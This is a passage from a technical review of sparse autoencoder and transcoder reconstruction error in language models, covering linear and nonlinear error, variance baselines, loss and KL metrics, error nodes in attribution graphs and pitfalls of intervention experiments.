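$B$ is the best-fitting matrix, and the regression also has a constant. The $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or a larger number of active latents. The abstract's summary of these results is "about half of the error vector".

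This $R^2$ is an average over the coordinates of the activation, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not equal the predictable share of the total error. Suppose one coordinate of the error has variance 9 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, and another has variance 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.9. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the regression predicts only 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 of a total variance of 10, or 18%.

#### What stays constant as dictionaries grow

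Engels and colleagues also measured the nonlinear error as a share of the variance of the activations, which they call the nonlinear FVU. If $R^2$ refers to the total error, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=\text{FVU}\times(1-R^2)$$

In the middle layers (layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one), the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across dictionary sizes when the number of active latents was fixed. At other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

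For layer 20, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total FVU as $0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The curve falls from 0.31 at 16,000 latents to 0.22 at a million. The error of the 16,000-latent SAE was about half linear and half nonlinear, or around 0.155 each. If the nonlinear part stays at that level, the linear part of the million-latent SAE's error is 0.22 − 0.155 = 0.065, or 30% of the total. Under this assumption, larger dictionaries reduce only the linear error, and they don't eliminate it, because the curve levels off at 0.186, above the nonlinear part's 0.155.

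Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. For every pair of layer-20 SAEs with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were good, but less so when the SAEs differed greatly in size. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank in larger SAEs, while the nonlinear error on each token barely changed.

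### How much predictability is automatic?

The activation contains the SAE's error, so it should predict the error to some extent whatever the error consists of. An $R^2$ of 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that the SAE has overlooked a lot of simple structure. The following baseline is this report's own reasoning, not a published result.

Consider one direction in activation space, and write the activation along it as $x=r+e$, where $r$ is the reconstruction and $e$ the error. Suppose that $r$ and $e$ are uncorrelated. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(e,x)=\mathrm{Var}(e)$, and the $R^2$ for predicting $e$ from $x$ is

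$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,x)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(e)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the FVU along that direction. If the SAE leaves 30% of the variance there unexplained, the activation predicts 30% of the error's variance, even if the error is pure noise.

To extend this to the whole vector, choose directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another, and assume that the same holds for the errors. Let $f$ be the FVU of each direction and $F$ the overall FVU, which is the average of $f$ weighted by each direction's variance. The predictable share of the total error is then

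$$R^2=F+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{F}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the weighted variance of $f$ between directions. Only the excess over $F$ shows that the SAE does worse in some directions than in others. Here are three SAEs with the same total error, spread differently over two directions of equal variance:

| FVU in each direction | Overall FVU | $R^2$ | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
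| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The SAE with 16,000 latents had an FVU of about 0.31 and an $R^2$ of about 0.5, so roughly 0.31 of the predictability is automatic and the remaining 0.19 is excess. An SAE would show the same excess if half of the variance lay in directions with an FVU of 0.07 and the other half in directions with an FVU of 0.55. The error would then be concentrated in some directions, but less than the paper's interpretation that the SAE mostly fails to learn large linear subspaces implies. An $R^2$ of 0.15, at the low end of the range, would require no concentration if the FVU were also 0.15.

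The baseline also explains some of the trends. More latents and more active latents both lower the FVU, so they should lower the $R^2$ too. If the error is the same in every direction, the nonlinear FVU is $F(1-F)$, which changes more slowly than $F$. As $F$ falls from 0.31 to 0.22, $F(1-F)$ falls only from 0.21 to 0.17. So a nearly constant nonlinear FVU is weaker evidence for a fixed component in the error than it appears.

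All this assumes that the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. This should be nearly true for a fully trained decoder on its training data, for the same reason that the residual of a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with its inputs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* partly checks this by measuring the relative reconstruction bias, which equals 1 if the error and the reconstruction are orthogonal on average. The values are close to 1 for Gemma Scope and for the paper's own medical SAEs. However, the measure sums over all directions, so opposite correlations in different directions could cancel.

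Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, which is consistent with a bias near 1. If the reconstruction and the error are orthogonal, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the activation, so a reconstruction 0.9 times as long as the activation leaves 1 − 0.81 = 19% of the squared length to the error.

Engels and colleagues considered whether $B$ merely undoes this shortening. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. They measured around 0.5. An error spread evenly over all directions would also give a cosine of 1 (apart from the effect of the mean activation), so the lower value is separate evidence that the error is uneven.

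The predictability of the error's length is harder to explain as noise. If the error were noise with the same distribution for every token, the activation would predict part of the error vector but not its squared length, at least for symmetric noise. An $R^2$ of 70% or more means the error's size depends systematically on what the activation represents.

### Missing features, dense signal and the SAE's own mistakes

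To explain their results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. The dense component could be noise or nonlinear features. An SAE with $m$ latents learns approximate versions $\hat w_i\hat y_i$ of the $m$ most common features, so its error has three parts:

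$$\text{SaeError}(x)=\underbrace{\sum_{i>m}w_iy_i}_{\text{missing features}}+\underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}(w_iy_i-\hat w_i\hat y_i)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

Missing features would explain why the length of the error is so predictable. Suppose the error consists of two orthogonal features, one with strength 2 when present and the other with strength 3. Let $a=2y_1+3y_2$. If only the first is present, $a\cdot x=4$, which is the squared length of the error. If both are present, $a\cdot x=4+9=13$, which is right again. The fit is imperfect if the strengths vary, but it can still be good. For independent strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is 0.90. (The paper gives 0.73 because of an arithmetic slip.)

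Under this hypothesis, missing features and the dense component should be mostly linear error, while the SAE's own mistakes should be mostly nonlinear error because the encoder is a nonlinear function of the activation. This would explain why the linear error shrinks in larger dictionaries, which have fewer missing features, while the nonlinear error stays about the same.

#### Training new SAEs on each part

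If the linear error contains more missing features than the nonlinear error, a second SAE should find more features in it. Engels and colleagues took the layer-20 SAE with 16,000 latents, whose error splits about evenly between the two, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error about 59%. They then had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each SAE and predict from the descriptions where the latents were active. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the latents of the linear error. The length of the linear error was also easier to predict from the activation than the length of the nonlinear error.

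These differences go in the expected direction, but they are modest, and the linear error has a built-in advantage. It is a matrix times the activation, and if the activation is a sparse sum of features, then

$$Bx=\sum_i w_i\,(By_i)+B\,\text{Dense}(x)$$

Apart from the dense term, this is also a sparse sum, with the same strengths but transformed directions. An SAE could therefore find recognisable latents in the linear error even if the first SAE had missed no features and only learned some imprecisely. Both new SAEs also left more than half of the variance unexplained, so neither part of the error looks like a simple collection of sparse features.

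In a separate test of the model's predictions, both halves mattered roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

#### A synthetic test that worked and one that failed

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Engels and colleagues built artificial activations whose ingredients they did know:

1. They used the SAE's reconstructions as activations, which makes each activation a sparse sum of known directions.
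2. They removed some of the latents from the dictionary, to imitate missing features.
3. They added Gaussian noise to the activations, to imitate a dense component, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its mistakes.
4. They estimated the dense and introduced components with the same regressions as before, and compared the estimates with the amounts of noise.

The estimates tracked the right kind of noise:

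| Where they added the noise | Correlation with the estimated dense component | Correlation with the estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| SAE output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The noise in the SAE's output was independent of the activation, so no regression could predict it, but real mistakes may be partly predictable. For example, an SAE that makes every latent 10% too small introduces an error that is partly a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method would underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense component.

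The method failed on a second kind of artificial data. Each activation was a sum of about 100 random directions, drawn from 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space. Engels and colleagues removed some of the directions to imitate missing features and added no noise. Since there was no dense component or introduced error, the reconstruction and the linear error together should have explained all the variance, however many features were missing. Instead, the explained variance followed a parabola as more features were removed, and was lowest when a medium share was missing. Engels and colleagues attribute this to random vectors being poor substitutes for real features, and cite other work that found the same.

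The baseline above predicts this parabola. With so many random directions, both the missing and the learned features point everywhere. If the missing features account for a share $p$ of the variance, the FVU is therefore about $p$ in every direction, and so is the $R^2$. The nonlinear FVU is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when nothing or everything is missing and peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half. At that point, a quarter of the variance would look like nonlinear error even though the SAE had missed only linear features.

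The method can separate missing features from the SAE's mistakes only if the missing features lie in different directions from the learned ones. The first test met this condition well enough, but it removed features that an SAE had already found. Features that no SAE has found may overlap more with the learned ones. Engels and colleagues say in their appendix that when the directions overlap, the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error. Some of the nonlinear error could therefore consist of missing features.

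#### A better encoder and help from earlier layers

If the nonlinear error came from an encoder that chooses the wrong latents or the wrong strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the layer-20 SAEs and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good combination of the same number of latents for each activation. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They suspect that the search mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as latents that are too weak. So if the SAE causes the nonlinear error, most of that error must come from the dictionary or from the limit on active latents, unless gradient pursuit misses much better combinations.

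They also tried to predict the error from earlier parts of the network. SAE reconstructions of the previous activation and of the attention and MLP outputs in between each explained 6–10% of the total error at layer 20, and 4–14% of the nonlinear error. Earlier parts of the network can therefore predict a little of what the SAE misses, but most of the error remains unexplained.

The SAE's reconstruction explained much more of the nonlinear error, about 50%. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is $x-\text{Sae}(x)-Bx$ and so contains the reconstruction. Under the baseline assumption that the error is equally large in every direction, the reconstruction would automatically explain a share $F$ of the nonlinear error, or about 31% for this SAE.

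### Why a sparse code loses dense signal

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that shows why a dense component would end up in the error. The theorem considers an activation with two parts. The first is a cue along a single direction, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning. The second is a random signal spread evenly over $N$ other directions, which represents the many ways to phrase the same reasoning. The dictionary contains all these directions, so it could reconstruct the activation perfectly if there were no sparsity limit.

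Now allow only $K$ active latents. The cue survives as long as it is among the $K$ largest entries. The captured share of the spread-out signal, measured by its squared length, is on average at most

$$\frac{K}{N}\bigl(2\ln(2N)+2\bigr)$$

This share goes to zero as $N$ grows while $K$ stays fixed. With 50 active latents and 4,000 directions, the bound is 25%, and a direct calculation for Gaussian signals gives about 10%. An SAE would therefore lose around 90% of this signal even with a perfect dictionary.

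SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' values, instead of limiting the number of active latents, lose even more of a spread-out signal. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a cue of size 1 and a signal of total size 1 spread over 4,000 directions, the code keeps the cue at 0.95 but keeps less than 0.2% of the spread-out signal. Each of the 4,000 entries is so small that encoding it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error.

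Ma and colleagues offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of trained SAEs. It assumes that the dictionary's directions are orthogonal, so their number can't exceed the activation's dimension. Real dictionaries have many more latents than dimensions, and some of those latents could match common combinations of the spread-out signal. The theorem makes a dense residual plausible, but it doesn't establish that language models contain such a signal or that the signal causes the floor Gao and colleagues found.

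A dense component would not necessarily be nonlinear error. If it had its own directions, the SAE would miss nearly everything in those directions, but a linear map could recover the component from the activation. If it shared directions with learned features, a linear map could recover only part of it.

### Medical SAEs

Some of the error depends on the SAE's training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* repeats the tests of Engels and colleagues with JumpReLU SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples with 50 million tokens. These SAEs use activations from layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, as many Gemma Scope SAEs do. They explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of comparable size. Their error vectors and the lengths of those vectors were harder to predict from the activations, and their nonlinear FVU was higher.

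The paper concludes that a specialised dictionary learns most of the linear structure in its domain and leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder. The total error is smaller. But the nonlinear FVU is a share of the activations' variance, so a higher value means the nonlinear part was larger in absolute terms, although the paper describes it as smaller.

Given the baseline, any SAE with a lower FVU should show lower predictability, so the lower predictability is little evidence about the kind of error that is left. The higher nonlinear FVU is more informative, because if the error were evenly spread, the nonlinear FVU would fall along with the total whenever the total is below 0.5. The rise suggests that Gemma Scope's error on medical text was concentrated in certain directions, and that the medical SAEs learned to reconstruct them. This supports the view that a general-purpose SAE's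 error includes missing features.

The comparison also favours the medical SAEs, because they were tested on the kind of text they were trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data need more active latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. An FVU measured on general web text may therefore understate the error on the specialised or unusual inputs that an investigator cares about.

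### When one direction hides the error

The overall FVU is also too optimistic when a single direction dominates the variance, as massive activations can cause. Delisle and Tan derive a correction. Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The overall FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}}+(1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

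$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

If one direction has 80% of the variance, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and a reported FVU of 0.05 becomes 0.25 for the other directions. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models that Delisle and Tan measured.

The same effect can distort the comparison between $R^2$ and FVU. Suppose the dominant direction holds 80% of the variance and has an FVU of 0, while every other direction has an FVU of 0.25. The overall FVU is then 0.05, but the predictable share of the error ($R^2$) is 0.25. The autoencoder misses the same fraction of the variance in every direction but one, yet someone who compared the two numbers would conclude that the error was concentrated in a few neglected directions. When one direction dominates, the right baseline for $R^2$ is the FVU of the other directions.

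This correction hardly changes the results of Engels and colleagues. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of tokens and the scaling of the activations. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to the same length before training, and for their GPT-2 SAEs the ratio is 1.03 on the scaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. For Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, the ratio was typically about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection, has a ratio of 2.1, so its total FVU is about half the FVU outside the dominant direction.

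A dominant direction can also add to the error by using up latents. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three of the models spent about 63 of their 64 active latents on features that partly point along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The error in the other directions fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% for the other models. Some of the error in Qwen's SAEs therefore came from the dominant direction rather than from noise or rare features, and it disappeared without a larger dictionary.

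## How much of a model's behaviour runs through the reconstruction error?

The FVU measures how large the reconstruction error is, but not how much later layers depend on it. To measure that, researchers ablate the error by replacing $x$ with $\text{Sae}(x)$, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. A common measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

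Here $P_i$ is the original model's probability that the next token is $i$, and $Q_i$ is the probability after the replacement. The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more.

### SAE errors and random changes

A KL divergence is hard to judge by itself, because a random change of the same size might disturb the model just as much. In 2024 Gurnee therefore tested SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced every activation at one layer, first with its reconstruction and then with a random point equally far from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions shifted the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few bad tokens can't explain the gap. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was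 only 0.9 to 1.7.

Two simple explanations did not account for the gap in the residual stream. The first is shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be shorter than the activations. Changing only the activation's length had too small an effect to explain the gap, although length explained more of it for the attention SAEs. The second is that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might be similar and add up, while independent random changes would not. Gurnee tested this by replacing the activation at a single token. The reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random change on the predictions at that token and the next, with one exception in the last layer.

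The gap varied a lot between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random changes. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random change, and others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but rare tokens did not have larger gaps than common ones.

For a small change $e$ to the activation, the KL divergence is approximately

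$$D_{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top F e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Random changes point in all directions equally, so they measure the average sensitivity. A ratio above 1 means that the SAE's error lies in directions to which the model is more sensitive than average.

Even a good SAE could have an error that affects the model more than a random change of the same size. Suppose half of the directions in a high-dimensional space hold 90% of the activations' variance, and later layers use only those directions. A random change has 50% of its squared length in those directions. If an SAE misses the same fraction of the variance in every direction, its error has 90% of its squared length there, so it has 1.8 times the effect of the random change.

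Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random baseline with a more realistic one. They changed each activation in the direction of the difference between two other activations, chosen at random. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappears with this baseline. In the example above, the difference between two activations also has about 90% of its squared length in the half that matters, so it does as much damage as the SAE's error, which may be why the gap disappears.

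The replies undermine the claim that SAEs make unusually harmful errors, but they don't change the measured effect of inserting the reconstructions. If an error disturbs the model as much as an equally long step towards a real activation, it affects what later layers compute.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters SAEs

Papers on SAEs often report a different measure:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

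$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after removing the activation, for example by setting it to zero. A score of 100% means the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation.

Scores tend to be high because removing the whole residual stream at a layer greatly increases the loss. Suppose the model then assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens, for a loss of $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$. If the original loss is 2.3 and the SAE raises it to 2.7, the score is $(10.8-2.7)/(10.8-2.3)$, or 95%. But an increase of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a third. Even a reconstruction that preserved only the overall frequency of each token might have a loss of 7.5 and score 39%.

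The loss also ignores how the model divides probability among incorrect tokens. Suppose the original model gives 0.3 to the correct token, 0.6 to token A and 0.1 to token B. With the reconstruction, it still gives 0.3 to the correct token but swaps the probabilities of A and B. The loss is unchanged, so the loss recovered is 100%, although the model's top choice is different and the KL divergence is 0.9. Some changes among incorrect tokens may not be worth explaining, but someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer can't ignore how it divides probability among them.

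Engels and colleagues used a stricter scale when they compared the effects of the linear and nonlinear error. On that scale, 0% is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and 100% is the loss of the original model. They added each part of the error separately to the reconstructions of the layer-20 Gemma SAEs and measured how much of the gap it closed. Each part closed the gap roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps closed slightly more than its size would suggest.

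In this test, both the linear and the nonlinear error affected the model's predictions, and at this layer the nonlinear error barely shrank as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries may therefore not restore all the lost performance, as they eventually might if only the linear error mattered. The test averages over ordinary text, so it can't rule out that one kind of error matters much more for a particular behaviour.

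### Error nodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model gets from a prompt to one output token. Its nodes include the active latents, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. Error nodes carry the reconstruction error, so the numbers add up to the model's actual output.

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with transcoders instead of SAEs. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token's vector separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a sparse code like an SAE's. In their cross-layer version, a latent at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

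Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder has 10 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The latents alone therefore often fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, partly because errors compound from layer to layer. For Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7% with 30 million latents.

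To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt.
2. Record the transcoder's error at every layer and token.
3. Add these errors back as constants.
4. Keep the attention patterns, and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, at their original values.

Adding the recorded errors back to the transcoders' predictions reproduces the original model exactly. If $y$ is the output of the first MLP layer and $\hat y$ is the transcoder's prediction, adding the error gives $\hat y+(y-\hat y)=y$. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, so its latents take the same values and adding its recorded error restores its original output. The same argument applies to every later layer.

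An explained part and its residual always add up to the original, so the match would be exact even if the transcoder always output zero. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is good.

The match between the replacement model and the original model holds only for the unmodified prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point. When they perturbed both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers.

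Because each error is a recorded constant, the graph can show how much it contributes to a later latent but not what produced it.

Some explanations work well despite these gaps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the effect claim that the Texas latents influence the answer, whatever the error nodes contain.

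Other explanations fail because of the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the latents related to refusal. They suspect that the transcoder does poorly on this prompt because the prompt is so unlike typical text. This seriously limits the study of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often use unusual text. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

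### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the absolute strengths of the edges, scaled so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other along all paths is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

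- The **completeness score** is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or input tokens instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The **replacement score** is the share of the output's influence that one can trace back to the input tokens along paths made up only of latents.

An error on a path reduces the replacement score even if the rest of the path is explained, while completeness gives partial credit. Here are the scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

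| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder and the separate transcoders have almost the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores, possibly because paths through the separate transcoders have more steps. If every node gets a share $c$ of its input from explained sources and every path has $n$ steps, the replacement score is $c^n$. The figures in the table fit this formula with about two steps for the cross-layer transcoder ($0.80^{2.2}\approx0.61$) and four for the separate ones ($0.78^4\approx0.37$). Ameisen and colleagues report similar average path lengths, 2.3 and 3.7, for another prompt.

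The cross-layer transcoder therefore seems to score higher mainly because its paths are shorter, not because errors contribute less to each node. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the separate transcoders shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph describes its mechanism less accurately despite having the higher replacement score.

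The full graphs are too large to read, so researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55, the default setting, lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Some of a published graph's residual is therefore material that the transcoder captured but the researchers removed to make the graph readable.

The scores also miss two gaps in the explanation. First, they count a latent as explained even if its label is wrong or vague, and Ameisen and colleagues say that labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a latent is active. Second, the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so a graph with no error nodes could still leave out the most important step. In one example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer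 "B" to a latent that responds to the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model determined which option was correct.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies both scores to whole conversations. Ordinary graphs become unwieldy at this length because they have separate nodes for every token, so the paper trains SAEs on the average activation over a turn (one message from the user or the assistant). It also introduces a nested SAE, in which half the latents must reconstruct this average while all of them together reconstruct the individual tokens.

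Der and colleagues tested 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. At all three conversation lengths (two, four and six turns), the nested SAE had the highest completeness and replacement scores, followed by an ordinary SAE and then the turn-averaged one. Error nodes therefore had less influence with the nested SAE than with the ordinary one, even though the nested SAE reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse, with a normalised error of 0.167 compared with 0.162. This is only weak evidence that reconstruction error and the influence of error nodes can diverge, because the difference in error is small and the reconstruction figures appear to come from a different layer than the graphs. Both scores also increased with conversation length, and the researchers leave the explanation to future work.

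### Adding the error back

Researchers who edit a latent usually keep the reconstruction error in place. If they change latent $i$ from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, and its direction is $d_i$, the new activation is

$$x'=\text{Sae}'(x)+\text{SaeError}(x)=x+(a_i'-a_i)\,d_i$$

where $\text{Sae}'(x)$ is the reconstruction from the edited code. Everything in the activation stays the same except the contribution of this one latent.

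Without adding the error back, the experiment would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the missing error. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80%. Inserting the reconstruction lowers this to 60%, and also setting a latent to zero lowers it to 50%. Someone comparing 80% with 50% would attribute a 30-point drop to the latent, but 20 of those points come from the missing error. With the error added back, zeroing the latent might lower the probability from 80% to 70%, and that drop is due to the edit alone.

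The method has the same weakness as correcting a concept while holding a side channel fixed. If the error contains a copy of the latent's information, the experiment measures the latent's own effect correctly but underestimates how much the model relies on the concept. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, to change the output meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the relevant mechanisms, and copies in the error are one possible reason.

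#### When the error would have changed too

A different problem arises if researchers keep the old error at a later layer than the one they edited. In the real model, an edit at layer 3 changes the whole activation at layer 4, including the part that the layer-4 SAE misses:

$$\Delta x=\Delta\,\text{Sae}(x)+\Delta\,\text{SaeError}(x)$$

An experiment that updates the latents at layer 4 but keeps the old error leaves out the last term. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this omission matters in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Li used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of which are active at a time.

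Li compared two ways to predict how the latents at layer 4 respond to an edit at layer 3. Standard attribution graphs, like the earlier sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, assume that the same latents stay active. Li's "margin graph" predicts a new score for every latent and then selects the top 16 again. It predicted the latents much better. When Li set one latent at layer 3 to zero, the median relative error was 0.121 for the margin graph and 0.739 for the standard graph, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

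Next, Li inserted the predicted latents into the model, together with the old error, and let it continue. The task was subject-verb agreement, and the outcome was how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form, measured as a difference in logits (the scores from which a model computes its probabilities). These are the average errors over 4,893 interventions:

| Prediction | Error in the change of the logit difference |
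|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The method with the more accurate latents did worse than assuming the edit had no effect. The cause is the hard cutoff in TopK SAEs. Suppose latent A has a score of 0.50 and latent B a score of 0.49, and only one of them can be active. A slight edit raises B to 0.51, so B replaces A. The reconstruction loses 0.50 along A's direction and gains 0.51 along B's. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the reconstruction moves by about 0.5, although the activation has hardly moved. The error therefore moves almost as far in the opposite direction. If the experiment holds the error fixed, the model receives a large change that would never have occurred.

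In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one latent switched which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The part of the reconstruction's change caused by this switching was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the change in the activation itself. The standard graph avoids most of this problem because it ignores the switches.

The corresponding figure was only 0.045 in a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise gradually from zero. Keeping the old error may therefore be much safer with ReLU SAEs, although Li tested behaviour on only one TopK pair and one task.

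Omitting the reconstruction error can also make predictions across several layers inaccurate. To predict the effect of an edit two layers later, Li predicted the latents at the middle layer and then decoded them. The relative error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, hardly better than assuming no change. A linear approximation that followed the full activation through both layers had an error of 0.053. The latent-based predictions lost nearly all of this accuracy because decoding the middle latents leaves out the change in the middle layer's error. For these SAEs, an explanation that passes only from latent to latent can miss most of an effect, even when each latent's meaning is clear.

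### Graphs from different training runs

Attribution graphs also depend on the training run that produced the SAEs. Li trained pairs of SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M from six random seeds. Their reconstruction errors were almost identical across seeds, with an FVU between 0.109 and 0.110 at the first layer and about 0.155 at the second.

To compare two runs, Li wrote each latent's direction in one run as a combination of a few directions from the other, then used these combinations to reconstruct one run's graph from the other's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than an empty graph. For the latents active in the first run, the score was 0.85 when the reconstruction could use all of the second run's latents, but 0.47 when it could use only the active ones. Published graphs usually show only active latents, so the lower score is more relevant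 for comparing them.

Most of the loss involved latents that had narrowly missed the cutoff in the second run. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. Even two runs with the same starting point but a different order of training data lost a similar amount.

The two runs therefore contain much of the same structure but show different parts of it. A latent missing from one run's graph may have a counterpart in the graph from another run with the same reconstruction error, so a single graph is poor evidence for an absence claim. The comparison also counts against simple identity claims, because latents in different runs rarely correspond one to one. Only 20% of the directions in one run were matched well by a single direction in the other, without combining several.

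### Worse reconstruction, better behaviour

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the SAE with the smaller reconstruction error did not preserve the model's predictions better than the one with the larger error. This suggests that the size of the error does not determine its effect on behaviour.

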